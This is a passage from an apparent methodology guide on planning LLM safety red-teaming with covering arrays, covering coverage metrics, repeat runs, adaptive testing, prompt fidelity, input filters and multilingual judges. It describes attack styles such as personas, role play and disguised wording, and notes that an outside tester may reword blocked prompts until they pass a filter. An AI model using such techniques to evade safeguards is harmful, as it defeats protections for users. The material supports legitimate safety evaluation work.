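A generator has to obey the constraints while it builds the array, since deleting invalid rows afterwards can remove valid pairs. A row-by-row generator can do this by checking, before it accepts a value, that the row can still be completed validly. This is harder for a column-by-column generator because, as CoverTable's *Algorithm* documentation notes, a new column can conflict with constraints that the existing rows already satisfy. If every value of the new attribute conflicts with something in a row, the generator has to change that row and then restore any coverage lost.

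Constraints can also raise or lower the number of rows the array needs. Suppose three yes/no attributes each record whether a prompt uses a particular trick, and a prompt can use at most one trick. Three rows, each with a different trick, cover every valid pair, whereas three unconstrained yes/no attributes need four rows. If a fourth yes/no attribute records whether the user has a persona, each trick must appear both with and without a persona. That takes two rows per trick, or six in all, whereas four unconstrained yes/no attributes need only five. Serra and colleagues give an equivalent example and explain that forbidding a pair leaves one fewer pair to cover but also restricts which other pairs can share a row.

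They proved that, without constraints, there is always a shortest array in which each attribute takes its two values equally often, or as nearly as an odd number of rows allows. A forbidden pair forces some of the attributes involved out of this balance. Serra and colleagues conjecture that the unconstrained attributes can always stay balanced, and none of their experiments contradicted this.

Their experiments used 300 random tables with 10 to 50 two-valued attributes and 1 to 80 forbidden pairs. They wrote exact methods, which prove that an array is the shortest possible, and a faster heuristic that doesn't prove this. The heuristic solved more than twice as many tables as either of the two main exact methods, and its array was the shortest possible whenever those methods could check. When it finished, its array was at least as short as those from ACTS, AETG and four other standard heuristics,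 but it sometimes ran out of time where the others did not.

These results don't apply directly to a table like the chatbot's, whose attributes have four to ten values. The practical gain for prompt testing would be small anyway. A generator that returns 84 rows when 80 would be enough adds 5% to the number of tests, while testing each row with a second prompt would double it.

### Tools

Three free tools cover most needs. PICT, from Microsoft, builds arrays row by row. ACTS, from NIST, and CAGEN, from SBA Research, both use the IPOG family of methods. The tester enters the attributes, values and constraints, chooses a strength, and receives a list of rows.

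The rows still need checking against the constraints. In 76 of the 300 tables that Serra and colleagues generated, the constraints contradicted one another and no valid test existed, but ACTS still returned an array for each. A short script that tests every row against every constraint and counts the pairs takes a few minutes to write, and it catches both this problem and mistakes in the input file.

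### Measuring the coverage of existing prompts

Many testers already have prompts, from earlier red-teaming or from a public benchmark, and want to know which combinations these contain. The measure for this is t-way coverage:

**t-way coverage = (allowed t-way combinations that occur in at least one prompt) ÷ (all allowed t-way combinations)**

A covering array of strength t has 100% t-way coverage by definition. Before measuring the coverage of any other set of prompts, someone has to label each prompt with a value for every attribute. Labelling mistakes can make the coverage look higher than it is, for example if a labeller records a nurse persona whenever a prompt mentions a hospital.

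Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, work through a set of four tests with four two-valued attributes. In terms of prompts, it might look like this:

| Test | Language | Persona | Role play | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | English | none | no | plain prose |
| 0110 | English | nurse | yes | plain prose |
| 1001 | Swahili | none | no | JSON |
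| 0111 | English | nurse | yes | JSON |

Each of the six pairs of attributes has four possible pairs of values, for a total of 24 value pairs. The tests contain 19 of them, so 2-way coverage is 79%. The five missing pairs are Swahili with a nurse, Swahili with role play, Swahili with plain prose, a nurse without role play, and role play without a nurse.

That list is more useful than the percentage because it shows that Swahili occurs in just one test and that the nurse persona and role play always occur together. If both nurse prompts failed, nobody could tell whether the persona or the role play was responsible. Kuhn and colleagues recommend checking coverage separately for each pair of attributes. Here, coverage for persona and role play is only 50%.

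To fill the gaps, the tester can use the existing tests as the first rows of an array and have a generator add the rest. This example needs only two more rows. Swahili, a nurse, no role play and plain prose (1100) contains three of the missing pairs, and Swahili, no persona, role play and plain prose (1010) contains the other two. The result has six rows, one more than an array built from scratch, but it keeps all four original tests. PICT and ACTS can both extend existing tests this way. Kuhn and colleagues' tool can also list the missing combinations, or add tests until coverage reaches a chosen level below 100%. The same approach can raise an array from strength 2 to strength 3 without discarding the rows already run.

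A large test set written without regard to combinations can still leave gaps. Kuhn and colleagues describe three spacecraft software systems, each with more than 7,000 tests carefully written by engineers. One system had 82 attributes, most of them with two values. For 18% of the pairs of attributes, its tests missed at least one pair of values. The lower limit for covering every pair of values was only 36 tests, because the two largest attributes had six values each.

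### Comparing two sets of prompts

Coverage compares a set of prompts with everything the table allows. Sometimes the more useful comparison is with another set, such as the prompts that real users send. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, use a measure called set-difference coverage for this. For two sets A and B:

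**set-difference coverage of A relative to B = (t-way combinations in A but not in B) ÷ (t-way combinations in A)**

A result of 0 means that B contains every combination in A, and 1 means that it contains none of them. Suppose A is a log of two user prompts, 1100 and 0110, and B is the original set of four tests. The tests lack three of the 11 different pairs in the log, so the result is 3/11, or 27%. Swapping the sets changes the result to 58%, because 11 of the 19 pairs in the tests don't occur in the log. A high result in that direction is not a concern in safety testing, because attackers may send combinations that ordinary users never do.

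Cody and colleagues tried the measure on a network trained to recognise upright handwritten digits. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map that a second network made of the images. They then rotated the same images by six angles and, at each angle, separated the images with at least one pair of attribute values absent from the upright images. At 45 degrees, the network recognised only 18% of these images, compared with 49% of the rest. The gap appeared at every angle.

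This is good evidence that unfamiliar combinations can be harder to classify, at least for a small image classifier. The result also depends heavily on the choice of attributes. When the researchers left out the map region, the only attribute that changed much with rotation, coverage was no longer related to the network's errors.

Testers can also measure coverage inside the model instead of over attributes they declare. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs 100 harmful prompts through a model, extracts the 64 directions along which its internal activity varies most, and treats them as safety concepts. One of its six measures is the share of pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together. On three 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024, adding harmless prompts, which are irrelevant to safety coverage, raised older measures based on individual neurons by 22% on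 average for one benchmark, but raised the new measures by less than 1%. However, the new measures require access to the model's internals, and the directions have no names, so a missing pair doesn't show the tester what prompt to write. On one of the models, ordinary harmful prompts already activated almost every pair, so the pair measure had almost no room to rise.

### Would random prompts do as well?

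The simplest alternative to a covering array is to pick a value for each attribute at random, with equal chances. Any given pair of a risk category and an attack style is one of 80, so a random prompt misses it with probability 79/80. The chance that N random prompts include it at least once is:

**1 − (79/80)^N**

For N = 80, this is 63%. Reaching 95% takes 239 prompts, and it takes 397 on average before all 80 of these pairs have occurred. Random prompts do better on attributes with fewer values, as a comparison with the 80-row array for the chatbot shows:

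| Combinations | In the 80-row array | In 80 random prompts, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category and attack style (80 pairs) | 80 | 51 |
| All pairs (424) | 424 | 344 |
| All triples (2,652) | 800 | 677 |

The array has a clear advantage over the random prompts for pairs, but it covers only slightly more triples, 30% compared with 26%. If a failure depends on one particular triple of risk category, attack style and persona, the array has a 17% chance of including that triple and the random prompts have a 15% chance. A covering array is therefore much better than random sampling only up to the strength it was built for.

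Random generation is also useful when a table is too large for the usual methods. Kuhn and colleagues describe a problem with 358 attributes, for which standard generators would take very long or never finish. Testers generated random rows in under a second, measured their coverage, and added more until the rows generally covered over 98% of combinations of up to six attributes.

Kuhn and colleagues argue that the number of faults a test set finds depends on which combinations it contains, and not necessarily on how the tester produced it. The broadest support comes from Qin and colleagues, who measured 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and found that the share of value combinations a suite covers is a valid predictor of how well it detects faults. If so, a random test set with the same coverage as a covering array should find about as many faults, but it will usually need more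 tests to reach that coverage.

An older experiment suggests that full pairwise coverage isn't always worth the extra tests. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of five programs with 128 planted faults, in which changing one attribute at a time found as many faults as AETG's pairwise arrays, with fewer tests. They attribute this to the simpler approach already covering 75% of pairs when every attribute has two values. That share falls to 19% with ten values per attribute, and it was only 29% for the chatbot. The result is therefore weak support for testing a chatbot one attribute at a time, but it does suggest that single values may cause many of the failures.

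## Choosing the strength and the number of repeats

Because a language model's answers vary, the tester has to decide how many times to try each combination. Suppose a combination fails with probability p each time the tester tries it. The chance that n independent tries all pass is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough passes to bring this chance down to 5%:

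**(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05**

| Failure rate to rule out | Passes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single pass rules out only failure rates of 95% or more. Ruling out rates of 1% or more takes 299 passes, and doing that for all 80 pairs of risk category and attack style would take 23,920 prompts. With a smaller budget, the tester has to choose between trying more combinations and trying each one more often.

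### Three ways to spend 2,400 prompts

Suppose the chatbot's tester can afford 2,400 prompts. The smallest possible arrays of strength 2, 3 and 4 have 80, 480 and 2,400 rows, so each divides the budget exactly:

| Strength | Rows | Prompts per row | Prompts per risk-style pair | Prompts per risk-style-persona triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 for 80 triples, none for the other 400 |
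| 3 | 480 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 1 | 30 | 5 |

Every risk-style pair gets 30 prompts in all three plans. Each array is too small to repeat any combination of its largest attributes, so its rows are spread evenly over the 80 pairs. Higher strength therefore covers more triples without reducing the number of prompts per pair, and it tests each pair in more settings. In the 80-row plan, all 30 prompts for a pair share one persona, one language and one format, while in the 480-row plan they include all six personas.

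These are minimum sizes, which many tables can't reach, but the chatbot's table can. For strength 3, the rows are all 480 combinations of a risk category i, an attack style j and a persona k, with each attribute's values numbered from 0. Each row's language is (i + 2j + 3k) mod 5, and its format is (i + j + k) mod 4. For strength 4, the rows are all 2,400 combinations of these three attributes and a language l, and the format is (i + j + k + l) mod 4. A general-purpose generator may return more rows, which leaves fewer prompts for each row.

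The next table gives the chance that at least one prompt fails when prompts containing one particular combination fail at the stated rate and all other prompts pass. If an array contains only some of the triples or four-way combinations, the figure also accounts for the chance that the array contains the failing combination.

| What fails, and how often | 80 rows × 30 | 480 rows × 5 | 2,400 rows × 1 |
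|---|---|---|---|
| One risk-style pair, 5% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| One risk-style-persona triple, 5% | 13% | 23% | 23% |
| One risk-style-persona triple, 50% | 17% | 97% | 97% |
| One combination of risk, style, persona and language, 50% | 3% | 19% | 50% |

Moving from strength 2 to strength 3 makes a large difference if a triple fails often. If it fails only 5% of the time, all three plans will probably miss it. Strength 4 helps only with failures that need four values at once.

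The extra work of higher strength is mostly writing prompts. The 2,400-row plan needs 2,400 different prompts, each fitting its own specification, while a tester with 80 rows could write as few as 80 prompts and run each one 30 times. With one response per row, the tester also can't tell a row that always fails from one that failed by chance. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive models are to changes in a prompt, has this limitation because it runs each changed prompt only once. Its estimate of the effect of the changes therefore includes any variation from run to run.

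For the chatbot, 480 rows with five prompts each is the best of the three plans because it covers every triple and still allows some repetition within each row.

### Repeating a prompt or writing a new one

The five runs for a row could repeat one prompt or use five different prompts. Repeating a prompt shows whether it fails every time or only sometimes, while using different prompts for the same row shows whether the combination fails or only one wording of it.

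Some harmful requests get different verdicts on repeated runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small open models from 2024 and 2025, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different verdicts across runs. Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word, the verdict changed for 5% to 12% of prompts, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

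For one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the pooled verdict from all the runs 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and ten when pooling several temperatures. That many runs is enough to recover the pooled verdict on a prompt, but not to find rare failures. A prompt that fails one time in 20 will pass ten runs in a row 60% of the time.

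To estimate how often a combination fails, new prompts are worth more than repeats. Let each prompt have its own probability p of failing. With N prompts and R runs of each, the variance of the measured failure rate is:

**(B + W/R) ÷ N**

B is the variance of p between prompts, and W is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much the result varies between runs of one prompt. Adding runs per prompt shrinks only the second term, while adding prompts shrinks both.

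Suppose one prompt in five fails half the time and the rest never fail. The overall failure rate is then 10%, B is 0.04 and W is 0.05. With 30 responses to spend, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, depends heavily on how the tester divides them:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 30 prompts, one run each | 5.5 percentage points |
| 6 prompts, five runs each | 9.1 percentage points |
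| 1 prompt, 30 runs | 20.4 percentage points |

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both terms by running 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. The study used programming problems rather than safety prompts, and a fairly low temperature of 0.3, so repeats may be more useful for a chatbot that runs at a higher temperature.

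The best number of runs also depends on costs. If a new prompt costs c times as much as one more run, the formula in Zhou and colleagues gives the best number of runs per prompt as:

**R = √(c × W/B)**

In their data, W/B was about 0.28, so repeating runs became worthwhile once a new problem cost about 3.5 times as much as a run. Five runs per problem were best when a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. If a language model writes the chatbot's prompts cheaply, the tester should run each prompt once or twice. If an expert has to write each prompt and a translator has to check the Swahili, a few repeats make sense.

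A few repeats are useful in any case, because a single run per prompt can't separate B from W. Zhou and colleagues find that two or three runs are enough to estimate them. The tester can repeat a random sample of prompts, and separately rerun any failing prompt to see how often it fails. These reruns shouldn't count towards the overall failure rate, because they would inflate it.

A tester comparing two models should give both the same prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which compares four versions of a model on 200 prompts with eight responses to each, explains that the same prompts are often hard for different models. Comparing the models prompt by prompt cancels out this shared difficulty, as long as the analysis keeps each prompt's responses together.

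### Covering every combination several times

Designers can also build repetition into the covering array itself. In an array of index λ, every t-way combination occurs at least λ times. The arrays so far have had an index of 1. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call for research into higher values of λ for language models, because the 2023 model GPT-3.5 Turbo did not always give the same answer when they repeated a question with its options in the same order.

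The simplest way to reach an index of λ is to stack λ copies of an ordinary array, but for large tables this wastes rows. Calbert and Dougherty (2022), in *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index*, prove that for 2,000 attributes with seven values each at strength 6, about 6.0 million rows are enough to cover every combination once, and about 9.1 million are enough to cover every combination ten times. The second figure is only about 50% higher than the first, whereas stacking ten copies would multiply the number of rows by ten.

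The chatbot's table is too small for such savings. Covering each of the 80 risk-style pairs λ times takes at least 80λ rows, as many as λ copies of the 80-row array. However, the tester can cover more triples with the same number of rows by using an array of higher strength instead of copies. The 480-row array of strength 3 contains all 2,652 triples and contains every pair at least six times, which gives it an index of 6 for pairs. Six copies of the 80-row array would have the same number of rows and the same index, but would contain only 800 of the triples.

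A tester who can run only 160 or 240 rows can use two or three copies of the 80-row array. For each new copy, the tester takes the previous one and replaces every persona, language and format with the next value in its list, returning to the first value after the last. Each copy still contains every pair, and no risk-style pair appears with the same persona, language or format twice.

### Covering triples only among some attributes

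The strength doesn't have to be the same for the whole table. In a mixed-strength array, which software testers call a variable-strength array, every pair of attribute values occurs, and so does every triple or larger combination within a chosen group of attributes. Myra Cohen's *Variable Strength Covering Arrays* suggests higher strength for parts of a system that are closely related, heavily used or recently changed, or whose failure would have serious consequences. For a chatbot, the last reason might apply to risk category, attack style and language.

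Covering triples among some of the attributes sometimes takes no more rows than covering pairs alone. One of Myra Cohen's examples has 20 attributes with three values each and two with ten. Any array that covers every pair needs at least 100 rows, because the two large attributes have 100 pairs of values between them. An array of 100 rows can also cover every triple among the 20 small attributes. Covering triples among all 22 attributes took 305 rows.

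In another example, Myra Cohen describes using test results to identify which settings caused failures in a large software system. A strength-2 array had 116 rows, and a mixed-strength array of the same length also covered every four-way combination of six settings that seemed to cause many of the failures. With the mixed-strength array, the score for identifying the cause (1 is perfect) rose on three failures, from 0.69 to 0.79, from 0.34 to 0.51 and from 0.78 to 0.81. In the slides, Cohen calls the results on real data encouraging but inconclusive, because most causes were already easy to identify with weaker arrays.

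For the chatbot, covering every triple of risk category, attack style and language takes at least 400 rows, only 80 fewer than 480. Mixed strength is more useful if the tester has split attack style into three yes/no tricks, because an array of strength 2 can miss some mixtures of them. The tester can then require every combination of the three tricks with every language, or 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 40 combinations. This requirement leaves the split table's lower limit at 60 rows.

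### Moving the budget towards weak spots

All these plans fix the number of prompts for each combination in advance. The alternative is to test broadly at first and then run more tests on whatever fails. The red-teaming system in *CART* does this with Thompson sampling, a standard method for dividing trials among options whose success rates are unknown. After n tests of a risk category have produced f failures, the system represents the category's failure rate by a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution. It then draws a random number from each category's distribution and tests the category with the highest draw.

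The program draws a value that averages 0.57 for a category with three failures in five tests, and 0.14 for one with no failures in five. For an untested category, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the program keeps returning to categories it has rarely tested. Another model writes each new prompt, using earlier results and varying features such as persona, language and format.

In one run of 99 rounds, the first 12 rounds tested each of the 12 risk categories once and found no failures. The first failure came in round 13, and 58 of the 87 rounds after the initial scan went to two categories. The main experiments used 1,000 rounds per run for ordinary prompts and 3,200 for agents that use tools. The system found a higher failure rate than replaying stored prompts on every model where the researchers could compare the two, and replay found almost no failures on agents.

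This is good evidence that adapting the tests finds more failures, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from moving the budget, because the system also rewrote the prompts while the baseline replayed them unchanged. *CART* doesn't include a comparison with randomly expanded test sets on equal budgets, and leaves that to future work.

The main drawback of testing weak categories more heavily is that the overall failure rate no longer estimates how often the model fails across the table. Suppose two of the 12 categories fail 40% of the time and the other ten fail 2% of the time. Testing all 12 equally gives an average failure rate of 8%. Running two thirds of the tests on the two weak categories gives 27%, although the model is the same. *CART* therefore warns that its rates describe what the search found, not how common failures are in real use.

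Averaging the categories with equal weights removes part of this distortion. But in the 99-round run, the other ten categories shared only 29 tests after the initial scan, about three each, which is far too few to show that they are safe. A category that passes its first few tests by luck tends to get fewer tests later, so its low estimate may never be corrected. And because the program writes new prompts from earlier successes, even the rate within one category depends on the search.

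The measured failure rate also depends on which models write the prompts and judge the responses. With the same target model, it ranged from 8% to 77% across 49 pairings of prompt writer and judge.

A tester can get most of both benefits by splitting the budget. In the chatbot example, running two prompts for each of the 480 rows would use 960 of the 2,400 prompts and test every risk-style pair 12 times. The tester would calculate failure rates from these prompts alone and spend the other 1,440 on the rows that look weakest. But the first 960 prompts would have only a 46% chance of catching a pair that fails 5% of the time, compared with 79% if all 2,400 were spread evenly across the rows.

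### Predicting combinations without testing them

Another way to save prompts is to test small combinations and predict the results of larger ones. *TestifAI* does this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, by altering their inputs in several ways at once. The main experiments use three kinds of alteration, each with six levels of severity from 0 (no change) to 5, which makes 216 combinations. The system tests the 91 that involve at most two alterations and predicts the results of the other 125.

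Alterations often don't act independently, so the system predicts their combined effect by training a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the results for single alterations and pairs. If they did act independently, multiplication would be enough. A classifier that keeps 90%, 80% and 70% of its accuracy under three separate alterations would keep 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50% under all three.

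Across five classifiers, the average prediction error over groups of combinations was below 7 percentage points, and most of the classifiers required 60% to 80% fewer model runs. Training on the small combinations also gave better predictions than training on the same number of random combinations. Predictions were less reliable when all three alterations were severe, with errors of up to 11 points.

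These results only weakly support skipping triples in a chatbot test. Only one of the five classifiers, an older model called RoBERTa, handled language, and its task was to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. An average error of 7 points is also larger than the 5% failure rates that a safety tester may be looking for. *TestifAI* acknowledges that its predictions can go wrong when an effect appears only with three or more alterations, which is the kind of failure that an array of strength 3 is meant to catch.

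The method also needs far more data than the chatbot's tester has. It estimated accuracy for each combination from hundreds or thousands of inputs. The chatbot has 331 combinations, counting the default prompt and every change to one or two of its attributes, so 2,400 prompts would allow about seven for each. Severity levels, unlike personas and languages, have a natural order, which makes it easier to predict one level from its neighbours.

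After finishing an array of strength 2, a tester could still predict which missing triples are most likely to fail and test those first. *TestifAI* also recommends testing a modest number of triples when higher-order effects seem likely, because adding them improved its predictions.

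## Writing a prompt for each row and judging the response

If attack style 7 is all three tricks at once, the last row of the chatbot's 80-row array combines misinformation, all three tricks, engineer, Arabic, and JSON. Somebody has to turn this row into a prompt, and a judge has to decide whether the answer is a failure. Mistakes in either step can make a test set look more thorough than it is, or make two attributes seem to interact when they don't.

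### Templates and generated prompts

The simplest way to write the prompts is with a template, a fixed text with a gap for each attribute, so that no attribute is left out. The tester writes one sentence for the engineer and one for JSON, and a script inserts them into the prompt for each row that includes them. The synonym swaps of Garn and colleagues are similar, since the rest of the sentence stays the same. Two prompts from one template differ only in the inserted text, so if one keeps failing and the other keeps passing, the tester knows which words made the difference.

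The drawback is that every result depends on one wording, so an unconvincing sentence about the engineer makes every engineer row unconvincing. The sentences may also read awkwardly together, especially after translation, and some attributes don't fit into a gap. Disguised wording, for example, changes the request itself.

The alternative is to have a language model write each prompt from its row. Ugarte and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the safety category, writing style and persuasion technique, along with access to 20 earlier unsafe prompts for each category and three examples of each style and technique. A model can write five natural, differently worded prompts for one row, but the tester no longer controls what else changes between them. One of their published examples cites child psychologists and then asks how to discipline a child without physical or emotional abuse. The question is harmless,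 so a safe answer is no evidence that the tested model handles requests about child abuse safely.

Testers can combine fixed sentences with text written by a model. For the chatbot, a fixed sentence is enough to specify the format, while the persona and attack style benefit more from the variety in a model's writing.

### Checking that each prompt matches its row

Attribute fidelity is whether a prompt expresses the values in its row. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues, 2026) studied this for car searches. Six language models turned lists of values, such as a make, a price limit and a sort order, into 118,098 search queries. The researchers then audited the 927 queries, from a test pool of 9,000, that none of their trained parsers could read correctly. A panel of three language models judged that 345 of the 927 (37%) had drifted from the prescribed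 values.

These were the hardest queries, so 37% is not the overall error rate. The panel also flagged too many queries. In a sample of 100, it flagged 40, and one of the researchers agreed with only 24 of those.

The most common error was leaving something out. When the row called for a telegraphic style, the models tended to drop short words such as "under" and "within", which expressed the price or distance limit, so following the style attribute removed part of another attribute. Sometimes the models added values instead. One copied a persona's home town into a query that should have had no location.

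*Attribute-Aware Controlled Product Generation with LLMs for E-commerce* (2026) reports overall rates from a human check of 2,000 generated product texts. The text matched the prescribed attributes 94.2% of the time when the model had to change an attribute to another correct value, but 88.3% when it had to leave one out. If prompts show the same gap, testers should look closely at rows with no persona or a plain request, because the generator has to leave something out there.

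Asking for several attributes at once makes the task harder. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked models to write at five levels of a style such as humour, and scored how well the results matched the intended order, with 1 as a perfect match. For stories by Llama 3.2 11B, a small model from 2024, the score for humour fell from 0.81 to 0.33 when the prompt also set a level of persuasiveness. For the newer Qwen3 14B, it fell only from 0.92 to 0.88. Today's strongest models probably do better still, but a covering array depends on the model's ability to follow several attributes at once, because each row combines them.

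*A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) measures control over two attributes by the share of texts in which both are right, instead of averaging the two scores. The gap between these measures grows with the number of attributes. If a generator gets each of the chatbot's five attributes right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, 77% of its prompts match their row on all five.

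Coverage counted from the rows can therefore be higher than the coverage in the prompts. Take the four-row array from the first section, and suppose the generator forgets the nurse in one row:

| Row | Planned prompt | Actual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | English, no persona, plain prose | as planned |
| 011 | English, nurse, JSON | as planned |
| 101 | Swahili, no persona, JSON | as planned |
| 110 | Swahili, nurse, plain prose | Swahili, no persona, plain prose |

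The plan covers all 12 pairs, but the prompts cover only 10. The missing pairs are Swahili with a nurse, and a nurse with plain prose.

To find such gaps, the tester gives each prompt to a labeller, either a person or a second model, and hides the row because labellers tend to find what they expect. For every attribute, the labeller picks a value from the table or "unclear". The instructions also have to specify how exact a match must be. In the car study, for example, the panel accepted "Japanese car" for a Honda, but the researchers counted it as an error when they scored the parsers.

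The tester then calculates t-way coverage from the prompts' labels instead of the rows. If a prompt doesn't match its row, the tester can rewrite it, or keep it under its actual values and add new prompts for the missing combinations. If a model labels the prompts, a person should label a sample as well.

### Keeping the request the same across rows

Prompts can match every value in their rows and still differ in other ways that mislead the tester. If all the Swahili prompts are shorter than the English ones, or ask for something milder, any difference in failure rates between the languages is partly an effect of length or severity. This problem, called confounding, is a particular risk with generated prompts, because a model that writes every prompt from scratch can choose a different request each time.

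The remedy is to write the requests first and use the same ones in every row of a risk category. With the 480-row array and five prompts per row, the tester needs five base requests for each category, or 50 in total. Each category's five requests appear in all 48 of its rows, so every language, persona, attack style and format in that category is tested with the same requests. Ventirozos and colleagues did this by having each model write queries for the same searches under all nine prompt styles.

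However, the 2,400 prompts now use only 50 different requests, so the results may not hold for other requests. The tester can instead draw each prompt's request at random from a larger pool for its category. This makes comparisons between languages noisier but still avoids a systematic difference in the requests each language gets. Neither approach works for comparing risk categories, because a fraud request can't also serve as a weapons request. If the model fails more often on fraud than on weapons, the reason may be that the tester wrote milder fraud requests.

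Translating a request can change more than its language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested two open models from 2024 on the same prompts in up to ten languages. One prompt about copyright violations involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The reviewers of the Cantonese answers applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was no longer a violation. The report recommends adapting prompts to each culture. That makes the prompts more realistic but less alike, so someone who knows both languages should check that each version is still about equally harmful.

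The length of the added text can also confound the results. Personality instructions made the car queries 3.4 words longer on average, and Ventirozos and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control condition of the same length. A tester can add a neutral sentence about as long as the persona's introduction to the prompts without a persona, and record the length of every prompt for the analysis.

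Language may need to be two attributes, the prompt's language and the response's, because a Swahili prompt usually gets a Swahili answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) separates the two. Across 1,448 pairs of answers, telling models to respond in another language instead of English raised the share of harmful answers from 50.3% to 57.4%. The share rose in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo but fell in Swahili. The chatbot's tester could require every answer to be in the prompt's language, but the results would then apply to that combination, not to the prompt's language alone.

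### When a filter stops the prompt

Many chatbots have an input filter that can reject a prompt before it reaches the model. The row then looks covered, although the model was never tested on its values. This is another form of masking, the problem described earlier for rows that violate constraints.

A prompt blocked by a filter counts as a pass in a test of the whole product, because a real user would have met the same filter and received no harmful answer. In a test of the model alone, the prompt's result is missing, so the tester should leave the prompt out of the failure rate and count its combinations as covered only if another prompt covers them. A developer can then rerun the prompt with the filter off, while an outside tester may have to reword it until it gets through.

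Suppose the filter blocks every prompt that uses all three tricks. This stops ten of the chatbot's 80 rows and removes all 25 pairs that contain this attack style: ten with risk categories, six with personas, five with languages and four with formats. It also removes the pair of Arabic and JSON, because only the engineer's row at the start of this section contains it. The tester can recover this pair by adding one row that uses it with a different attack style.

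Counting blocked prompts as passes can also create a false difference between languages. Suppose a model fails on 20% of the prompts it receives in both English and Swahili, and the filter blocks a random half of the English prompts but none of the Swahili ones. The measured failure rate will be 10% in English and 20% in Swahili. This difference is real for the product and worth fixing, but the model itself is equally likely to fail in either language.

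A block is also weak evidence of what the model would have done. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models. Existing datasets labelled about half of the prompts malicious, but only 8.5% got a harmful answer from any of the models. Prompt and answer labels agreed for just 50.5% of the 41,944 answers. Part of the gap arises because some prompt labels marked attempts to override a model's instructions rather than requests for anything harmful. Even so, a filter that followed those labels would mostly block prompts that these models handled safely.

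A refusal by the model itself is different, because the model received the whole prompt, so it counts as a valid pass for that prompt. But if one value triggers a refusal every time, perhaps because that risk category is worded too blatantly, the rows that contain it can't show whether the other values would cause a failure together. The tester should therefore record whether each prompt was blocked, refused or answered, and write subtler requests for any value the model always refuses.

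Answers that make no sense can go missing in a similar way. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports how GPT-4o judged answers in ten languages from Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024. GPT-4o marked 94 of 311 Swahili answers as invalid, but none of the English ones. It judged 129 of the Swahili answers unsafe, which is 41% of all 311 or 59% of the valid ones. A tester should report the number of invalid answers for each language alongside the failure rate.

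### When the judge makes more mistakes in one language

When judging responses, language models can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Mishra and colleagues checked 1,050 answers and found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with one person on 95.4% and with another on 92.6%, while the two people agreed with each other on 92.6%. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with people about whether an answer was a refusal in 92.5% of 600 examples. Its errors were more often non-refusals labeled as refusals than the reverse.

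Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is when most answers are safe. The first person in the check by Mishra and colleagues marked 161 of the 1,050 answers as harmful, so a judge that called everything safe would have agreed with that person 85% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore recommends measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between Gemini and that person was 0.83.

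For a covering array, it matters more whether the judge is equally accurate for every attribute value. There is little evidence on this when the attribute is language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers that mention language model judges, but only 33 of them dealt with multilingual settings or languages with little training data.

Existing results vary widely. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a kappa between 0.81 and 0.84 for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, with 100 answers per language. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports about 0.64 across 12 South Asian languages, although its judge chose among four labels rather than two. In the exercise by Vij and colleagues, the judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in four other languages, including English and Swahili. Disagreements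 arose most often when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful content anyway. Most disagreements in English concerned privacy. In the other languages where the institutes tested attempts to get past safeguards, most disagreements concerned those attempts. Errors can therefore depend on a combination of language and risk category.

Swahili was much harder for the judges tested by Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*. Human annotators labelled Korean translations of the answers, with 50 prompts in each language. The table compares the judges' agreement with these annotators, and the share of answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, that each judge called unsafe on the full benchmark:

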